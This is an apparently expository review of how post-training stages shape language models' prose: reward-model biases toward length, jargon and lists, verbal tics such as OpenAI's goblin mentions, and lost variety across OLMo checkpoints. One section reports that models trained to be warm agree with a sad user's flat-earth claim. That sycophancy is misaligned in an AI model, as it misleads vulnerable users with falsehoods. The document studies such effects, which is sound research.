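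Even when format is controlled for, this design measures only the combined effect of post-training. It can't separate the effects of coding rewards, which Friedman blames for flat prose, from those of preference training, which Lambert blames.

### Adjacent checkpoints of an open model

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo and Tülu models from the end of each stage of post-training, typically SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. If answers become vaguer between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and the change isn't due to chance, something in the DPO stage caused it. Researchers have compared checkpoints this way to find the stage at which a model's answers become less varied.

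Each training stage combines several changes. A mannerism that first appears after the DPO stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model may come from the Qwen model that supplied the preferred answers rather than from DPO itself. The reinforcement learning that followed included chat as well as mathematics, so a change that appears at that stage wasn't necessarily caused by the mathematics rewards. The order of the stages may also matter, because each one starts from a model that earlier stages have altered.

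Checkpoints also need to be compared under the same sampling settings, and published scores often aren't. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested well-known reasoning models with the same prompts, answer checker and number of attempts. One small model, Open-RS3-1.5B, had a published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but scored 30.9% in the standardized test. Some other models did better than their published scores. On the AIME tests, the random seed and sampling settings alone can move scores by 3 to 5 points either way.

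Tu and colleagues also criticize comparisons that give a trained model many attempts at each question and its base model only a few. The equivalent for writing would be to compare the best of several drafts from one checkpoint with a single draft from another.

### Matched checkpoints and chance

To isolate the effect of one component of training, researchers train two models from the same starting point and change only that component. Tice and colleagues did this when they added documents about well-behaved AI systems, and others have done it with safety data. The main remaining problem is that repeating the same training produces a different model, because each run has its own random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples.

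Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce quite different scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, and spent several weeks building new training sets because accuracy wouldn't improve. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any of the effects they had been trying to explain. In the run that scored 68.7, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

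The language of the reasoning was far more stable. Before training, the models reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 cases, even when the question was in Greek. After training, all three runs consistently reasoned in Greek. This is a large improvement in communication for a Greek reader who wants to check the reasoning. Accuracy scores did not reflect it, and a single run would have been enough to show it.

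Researchers also cannot assume a standard amount of noise. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds on a school mathematics test ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, depending on the training method. DPO and SFT varied by about the same amount. But *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which also used three seeds, reports that DPO varied less than SFT in political agreement on all three of its base models. Researchers therefore need to repeat their own runs, and the number of runs depends on the size of the effect they hope to detect.

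Matched checkpoints have another weakness when one model gets an extra round of training, because any extra training can disturb a model. A placebo round of training helps address this. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos used RLVR to repair their model's answer format, the share of answers without the requested line fell from 24% to 2.5%. The share stayed flat in a control trained with random rewards, so the improvement came from the real rewards and not from the extra training itself.

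Another kind of control is a model that gets the same amount of training in the opposite direction. If both models get worse, the cause is probably something they share, such as the conversations or the extra training. If only one gets worse, the direction of training probably matters.

### Training models to be warm, and to be cold

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Nature, April 2026) used such a control to test whether friendlier models make more mistakes. Its 2025 preprint was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The training was meant to change style, and the possible side effect was on correctness. The complaint about bad prose is the reverse, since there the side effect is on style, but the same design would work for either.

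The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style. They told it to be empathetic, reassuring and informal, like a trusted friend, while keeping all the facts and adding little length. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten answers: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. The trained models sounded warmer than before, according to both an automatic measure and human raters.

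The test questions had checkable answers, and the original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

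Warm models did particularly badly when the user seemed vulnerable. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks, MMLU (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who relied on these tests would have missed the damage in four of the five models.

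Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for other explanations. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The control models were Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, trained on the same conversations but with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the test conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore didn't necessarily make a model less accurate, at least for models of this size.

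The cold training didn't match the warm training perfectly. It made GPT-4o unstable, so the researchers cold-trained that model at a lower learning rate, which meant each example changed it less. The cold answers were also meant to be direct and concise, so they differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. A model might learn to contradict people from the directness alone.

The article doesn't mention repeating any of the training runs with a new seed. Its 439,792 scored answers measure these models precisely but show little about how much the results would vary between runs. It is reassuring that all five models got worse, since that would happen only once in 32 times if each were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance.

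### A different control and a different answer

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the study lacked the most obvious control, training on the same conversations without changing the tone. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of each model was trained on ChatGPT's original answers and another on warm rewrites of those answers.

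Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both versions. Averaged over the three models, training on the original answers reduced accuracy by 7 points on misconceptions, 7 on trivia and 5 on medical questions, while training on the warm rewrites reduced it by 6, 7 and 5 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between long, everyday conversations and short factual tests.

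This is a serious challenge, but their control has a problem too. The original answers came from whatever version of ChatGPT people were using when they shared the conversations, so training on them may teach a newer model an older one's mistakes. In the Nature study, GPT-4o had at least rewritten the warm answers. On a test of whether models stay truthful under pressure, all three of Shi and colleagues' models did better after training on warm rewrites than on the originals, which suggests that the rewriting itself mattered.

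Their results also give some support to the original claim. They trained models on another set of rewrites that suited the tone to the topic, firm about questionable claims and warm only when someone needed support. On the same honesty test, these adaptive models beat the warm ones in all three cases. They did so again in a separate experiment in which GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers to the same prompts, scoring 42%, 51% and 62% against the warm models' 27%, 22% and 55%. Uniform warmth seems to make these models less likely to contradict a falsehood. On misconceptions and medical questions, however, the warm models in that experiment did at least as well as the adaptive ones.

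The two studies may also disagree because they used models of different sizes. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on GPT-4o and models with at least 32 billion parameters, and the only model that lost general knowledge in their study was the smallest. Shi and colleagues ran their control only on small models. Perhaps almost any fine-tuning on old chat logs damages a small model, while a large one gets worse only when it is trained to be agreeable. To test this, researchers would need to train small and large models on GPT-4o's rewrites of the same answers in warm, cold and ordinary tones, with several seeds for each.

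## Style: how a small bias in the reward becomes a habit

Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately trained their models to be warm, but nobody seems to have chosen many of the mannerisms that users complain about, such as "delve" or denials of things no one suggested. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Preference optimization can turn an occasional expression into a tic even when raters prefer it only slightly.

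### How training amplifies a slight preference

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, derives the model that best meets RLHF's goal of a high reward with little drift from the starting model. With the drift penalty and its weight $\beta$ written out, the quantity to maximize for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

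Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The values in the denominator don't add up to 1 across all possible answers, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

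The quantity to minimize is then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, and the first term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each answer its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose two answers are alike except that one contains a mannerism, and the reward model scores that one $\delta$ higher. Training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the bonus is always the same, and the mannerism is unrelated to the rest of the score, its overall odds rise by that factor:

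$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\; e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

A mannerism that appears in 5% of the starting model's answers has odds of 1 to 19. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, training multiplies those odds by $e^4$, or about 55. The odds become about 2.9 to 1, so the mannerism appears in about 74% of the trained model's answers.

Under the formula used to train reward models, a tiny bonus of 0.2 means that raters choose the answer with the mannerism in 55% of otherwise equal comparisons. The table shows how often a mannerism that starts in 5% of answers would appear after training, for several bonuses and penalties.

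| Raters choose the mannerism | Bonus $\delta$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2% | 0.05 | 6% | 8% | 13% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 8% | 13% | 28% |
| 55.0% | 0.2 | 13% | 28% | 74% |

Halving the penalty squares the factor, which is why the last column rises so steeply. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and bonuses vary from answer to answer, so these figures are a rough guide to what is possible. Under the formula, no bonus can raise the rate of a mannerism that the starting model never uses.

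### The goblins

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company described its investigation in *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026).

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time. The reward needn't have favored goblins by much, because the formula gives a rise of about 175% for a rare word when the bonus is roughly $\beta$.

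The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

This alone doesn't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to use language playfully and to enjoy the world's strangeness, which might lead any model to mention goblins sometimes. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

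Training applied that reward, which was meant to encourage a playful manner, only under the Nerdy prompt. But when OpenAI tracked creature words during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Under the formula, only Nerdy answers should have changed, because the optimum for one prompt doesn't depend on the rewards for another. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so habits can spread, and the goblins in other answers were a side effect of the Nerdy reward.

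Fine-tuning data may then have spread the habit further. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for SFT, so a word that the reward has made more common in the outputs also becomes more common in the examples. The next round of training then starts from a higher rate. If that round includes the same reward, the effects multiply, so two rounds that each raise the odds by a factor of 7.4 raise them by a factor of about 55 in total. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

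OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them.

This is good circumstantial evidence that a reward caused the habit, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model with only the Nerdy reward removed. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after mid-March, but OpenAI attributes that to retiring the personality, which removed a playful system prompt and wouldn't have undone any training. The 76.2% figure also shows only how often the reward favored creature words, not how strongly.

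OpenAI also reports no comprehension scores or task results that would show whether the goblins harm readers, though it says that people find them delightful or annoying. A programmer who reads an explanation of a bug that mentions a goblin probably understands the bug just as well. The investigation therefore gives strong evidence that a specific training step changed the outputs, but little evidence that the change made communication worse.

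### Overused words

OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to produce a particular manner, but ordinary raters could cause similar habits if they slightly preferred certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do.

In the first test, the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B were each given the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest. The Instruct model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human scientists had.

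This comparison, like any between a base model and an assistant, can only link the effect to post-training as a whole. To test the preference step, Juzek and Ward imitated it. They had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts and picked 30 pairs of about equal length, one version with many of the overused words and one with few. They left out "delve" and other notorious words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless ones.

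The raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This preference is statistically significant in Juzek and Ward's main test ($p < 0.01$), but that test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person gave up to 20. They also ran an analysis that allows for repeated ratings, and its standard error works out to about 1.6 percentage points. The preference is only about 1.5 of these standard errors above 50%, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. They report this analysis as significant too, but the test they give compares the preference with zero, and the comparison should be with 50%.

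Even a preference barely detectable in four thousand ratings would matter if it were real, because training could turn it into an obvious mannerism. A rate of 52.4% corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1, which with $\beta = 0.05$ would raise a habit's frequency from 5% to about 26%.

Raters may also turn against a word once they notice it. In pairs where the version with more overused words included "nuanced", they chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward saw something similar with "delve" in an earlier experiment with 201 people in India, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). A reward model trained on old ratings could therefore keep rewarding words that readers have since tired of.

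A follow-up covered more models. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, had base and Instruct models from six families continue 42,000 abstracts. For each word, they measured the share of 50-word passages that contained it in the human text ($H$), the base model's text ($B$) and the Instruct model's text ($I$). Their score for the effect of later training is

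$$\min(I - H,\; I - B) - \max(0,\; B - H).$$

If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the Instruct model's, the score is $8 - 2 = 6$ points. Subtracting the base model's 2-point excess over the human rate avoids attributing to later training the overuse that the base model already showed. High-scoring words included "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial".

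Juzek and colleagues also found that in five of the six families, the Instruct model's overall vocabulary was closer to human use than the base model's. For nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the words people complain about, this advantage shrank in two families and reversed in four. They call their score the "Triangulated Preference Shift", but the name is too specific, since the score can't separate the effects of preference optimization from those of SFT.

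### Rewarding nothing but length

Length is the simplest feature that a reward model can pick up. In 2023, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from it. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preference data: web questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with no reward model at all. The reward for an answer $y$ was

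$$1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer is exactly $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They set $L$ between 120 and 250, depending on the dataset, to make answers longer than the SFT model's. Model judges then compared the results with the SFT model's answers.

| Win rate against the SFT model | Learned reward model | Length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
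| Web questions | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on an answer's length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The judges' own preference for long answers, if they had one, can't fully explain this. On the web questions, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, compared with 100 for the SFT model and 230 for the model with the learned reward. Keeping the longest of eight SFT answers gave answers that were longer still, averaging 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged padding with repetition, so the model had to learn to write more descriptively. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate on these questions fell to 53%.

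The bias toward length had begun to grow before reinforcement learning started. In the web data, the preferred answer was the longer one in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same question correlated with their length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the pairs the reward model learned most confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, so it had little success learning anything subtler.

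They also tried tripling the drift penalty from their usual setting of $\beta = 0.04$, which is close to the value in the worked example. This cut the average answer to the web questions from 230 tokens to 120, as the formula implies, but made little difference on the other two datasets. Balancing the preference data by length worked better for the technical questions, cutting the average answer from 257 tokens to 148. The judges preferred these shorter answers to the longer ones 57% of the time.

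These were small models from 2023, and researchers have since learned to watch for length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, reviews this later work. In 2024, for example, Huang and colleagues corrected the scores of 33 reward models for length, which raised the models' average on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 3.11 points. Other researchers began correcting evaluations for length too.

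Outputs kept getting longer anyway. The paper cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average length has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and 5 a year for reasoning models. A preference for long answers isn't necessarily the cause, especially for reasoning models, which may get more problems right by working through them at length. On the simple questions in YapBench, newer models were only slightly wordier than older ones.

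### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Reward models can favor other features in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for bias toward length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. In the jargon example, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

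The reward models favored the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They favored jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They favored the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of those pairs. The vagueness result is less secure because three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. The reward models favored lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much. The reward models did not especially favor flattery, although model judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

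These reward models may have learned to favor jargon from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people mostly rejected it. Perhaps expert answers often contain jargon, and the raters were choosing the expertise. If so, a reward model could learn to reward a style that raters dislike, because in its training data that style came with something they valued.

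Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although it rose slightly for lists and flattery. Their RewardBench scores barely changed. The researchers didn't train an assistant with the corrected reward models, so how much its writing would improve is unknown.

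*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) showed that biasing less than 1% of a reward model's training data can give it a strong bias towards particular formatting. Later training readily exploited this bias, since changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving the answer.

All of these features are sometimes useful, so counting them can't show whether a model overuses them. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" by judging whether each use was needed. For example, saying that the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk helps a user who has just upgraded the processor to no effect, but is pointless if nothing has suggested that the processor was to blame. Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. Of 307 uses by the models, 52.8% were correct but unneeded,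 compared with a third of 33 human uses. A model labeled the uses first, and the researchers audited its labels.

Three of the five reward models that Peng and colleagues tested favored "not X, but Y" even where the context didn't call for it, scoring it above the reordered "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of those comparisons, excluding ties. The preference was just as strong when a separate model had rated the two versions equal in quality. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, also tended to prefer answers that kept the denial over answers that simply stated Y, and did so equally whether or not the context called for it. These comparisons come closer than a word count to measuring a fault in communication, because an unneeded denial makes readers consider a claim that nobody made. But Peng and colleagues didn't test whether readers understood the answers less well.

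### Does the habit come from the text or from the reward?

Some of a language model's habits clearly come from the training text it imitates and not from any reward. The share of passages containing "suggest" was 9.3 percentage points higher for the Instruct models that Juzek and colleagues tested than for the human scientists, but it was 9.6 points higher for the base models, so alignment training can hardly be responsible for the excess. For "furthermore", by contrast, the Instruct models' excess was 7.7 points, and the score for later training was 7.5.

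In the amplification formula, the text largely determines the starting probability, and the reward determines how much training multiplies it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) makes this argument about em dashes, tracing them to training text full of Markdown, a simple formatting language, and arguing that RLHF then raises or suppresses their use. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the Instruct version produced none, so later training had removed the habit. GPT-4.1 produced 10.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 9.09. Attributing those higher rates to RLHF is more speculative, since outsiders can't test the base models.

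The evidence points more firmly to post-training as the source of the overall "AI" sound of a model's prose. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings, and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Detectors may simply be better at recognizing text from assistants, because that is what their customers want to catch. But *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, which used grammatical features instead of a detector, also found that a Llama 3.1 base model came closest to human writing overall.

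The objection is stronger if "training text" includes the example answers used in SFT, which a model imitates without any reward. Peng and colleagues followed "not X, but Y" through the training of open models and found that both SFT and preference optimization tended to make it more frequent. The goblins in GPT-5.5's writing may also have come partly from its example answers, although an earlier reward had probably helped to put goblins in those examples.

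A more direct test is to change the reward while keeping the starting model the same. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small model, and measured repeated phrases in its stories. The model scored 11.51 before this training. Training it directly on a signal from checking its own work raised the score to 13.58 and made it insert stray non-English characters. Training it on comparisons between answers, with a curriculum, lowered the score to 7.52. The two methods differed in more than the reward, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. But both started from the same model, so the text that model had learned from can't explain the difference.

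## Sameness: where in training variety is lost

A model can repeat ideas as well as phrases. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using five wordings of the request "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character named Elias in 26%. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and "Mara", appeared in 88%.

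Each of these stories seems fine on its own, and their sameness is noticeable only when someone reads many of them, so the measures have to compare outputs with each other.

### Variety between texts and range within them

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three things. The first is variety among answers to one prompt, which a user sees by asking the same question again. The second is variety across prompts, or how much the writing changes when the request changes, say from a ghost story to a comic one. The third is range within one text, or how much it moves between topics, moods or styles. The lighthouse stories lack the first kind, since all five prompts are essentially the same request.

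The simplest way to measure variety is to count distinct word sequences, but this captures only variety in wording. To measure variety in meaning, researchers use a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between the embeddings of a model's answers shows how much the answers vary in meaning.

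A third measure, the Vendi score, gives the effective number of distinct answers. For $K$ answers, it puts the similarity of every pair into a $K \times K$ matrix, divides the matrix by $K$, and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the result. The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if they have nothing in common.

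Suppose two models each write four metaphors about time.

> **A.** Time is a river. Time is a thief. Time is a loan. Time is a wheel.

> **B.** Time is a river. Hours flow like water. Our days drift downstream. Minutes stream steadily past.

If the similarity between any two answers is 0.4 for model A and 0.9 for model B, the eigenvalues are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 for A, and 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025 for B.

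| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Model B has more varied wording, but it has really had only one idea.

Real models can change in this way during training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a base model, Olmo 3 7B, with those from the reasoning model made from it. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may be only because the reasoning model had stopped looping, a common fault of base models in long outputs.

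Training can also increase some kinds of variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that SFT on human-written essay feedback made a model's comments more varied in teaching approach but more repetitive in vocabulary. The model also exaggerated the human habit of asking questions, which appeared in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments it was trained on.

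Averaging several measures can therefore hide a change. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) applied four preference methods to the same small model and averaged three measures of diversity. The resulting models had about the same average diversity, but on the embedding measure alone, their answers were generally less varied than those of the SFT model they started from.

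### The loss at each stage

Three studies from 2026 follow open models from the Allen Institute for AI through training. Karouzos and colleagues covered the most tasks, 15, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, spread across three training lines. The Think line is trained to reason at length before answering, with SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line is trained to answer directly, and its SFT data came from more sources. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

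Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested the older OLMo 2 7B with a measure of surprise. A separate base model reads ten answers to the same prompt in sequence. If the first nine make the tenth easy to predict, the answers are alike. The score is

$$C \times a_{10}, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar h},$$

where $a_{10}$ is the surprise of the tenth answer after the other nine, in bits per byte of text, and $\bar h$ is the average surprise of each answer on its own. The factor $C$ keeps random gibberish, which is always surprising, from counting as diverse. On sets of human-written texts built to be either varied or repetitive, a cutoff on this score sorted up to 85% correctly, compared with 90% for an embedding measure.

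In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues cut off human-written fiction partway through and had four checkpoints of OLMo 32B continue each story five times. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a set of writing workshops and a self-publishing website.

The table shows how much of the base model's variety among answers to one prompt was left after each stage.

| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
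|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, embedding distance | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, embedding distance | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B, surprise score on general requests | 100% | 68% | 59% | 58% |
| OLMo 32B, variance among continuations of *New Yorker* stories | 100% | 83% | 37–43% | 37–43% |

Most of the loss of variety comes before the last stage, but the shares lost at SFT and DPO vary by model. In OLMo 2, about three quarters of the loss comes at SFT. Khoriaty and colleagues had predicted that variety would fall at SFT and again at DPO, and both falls were statistically significant. In the fiction study, most of the loss came at DPO.

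In the Instruct row, SFT started from a Think model that had already been through SFT, and this second round raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. So SFT doesn't necessarily reduce variety, and the data must matter. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that two teachers were too few for the Think line. They also tested whether reasoning before answering was reducing variety, by making the Think models answer without it. Accuracy fell but variety hardly recovered, which ruled out that explanation. The two sets of training data differ in other ways too, so the number of teachers remains a plausible guess.

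In the RL-Zero line, reinforcement learning alone left 93% of the base model's variety on average, and 88% when the rewards were for code. This is evidence against coding rewards as the main source of sameness, but Friedman's claim is that they flatten a model's voice, which includes more than variety, and commercial developers train for much longer. The RL-Zero models' stories also weren't much better than the base model's, winning only about half of their comparisons. Rewards can still narrow a model on the task they target. On school mathematics, the Instruct line's reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety in one step.

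### Flatter stories

Li and colleagues also measured variation within a single text. They computed the distance between each sentence's embedding and the previous one's, then how uneven those distances were. A story that dwells on a scene and then suddenly leaps elsewhere scores higher than one that moves in equal steps. For *New Yorker* stories, the base model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the human ones, the SFT model's were 15% less uneven, and the final model's 22%.

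Between the base model and SFT, the variance in style across different stories dropped by 86%, while the variance among five continuations of one story dropped by 17% and the unevenness within a continuation by about 7%. The 86% drop is less alarming than it looks, because the base model's style had varied six times as much as the human writers'. The base model also received only the raw story, while the later checkpoints received an instruction in a chat template, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of format.

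Emotions became more muted. A classifier found conflict in about 20% of the human sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Neutral sentences made up 29% of the human writing, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's. The final model is closer than the base model to the human rate of conflict (about 12 points too low, compared with 27 too high), and the two are about equally far from the human rate of neutral sentences. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' claim that training overshot and left the model further from human writing than it had been.

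More worryingly, the final model wrote much the same way whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from the self-publishing website. The share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by up to 17.8 points between the three human collections, but by only 3.3 points between the model's continuations of them. Someone who asks for help with a story in a particular style would want the model to adapt to that style. But Li and colleagues didn't ask readers to judge the stories, and they make no claim about whether the stories got worse.

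### Was the sameness already in the base model?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that SFT reveals and amplifies sameness that a base model has already learned. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics. Learning the format was enough for the model to settle on a dominant image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time.

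One added example containing the model's favorite image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When the added example instead began "Time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt the metaphor and still used a river 48% of the time. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when given five to seven copies. Suitable prompts could also make base models converge without any fine-tuning.

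These results fit the amplification formula, in which training multiplies the probability of something the model might already have written. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT is a catalyst for sameness rather than its cause. But if the model would have given varied answers without SFT, then SFT did cause the change, even if the tendency was already there. Their result matters more for fixing the problem, since adding a few unusual examples to the training data may do very little.

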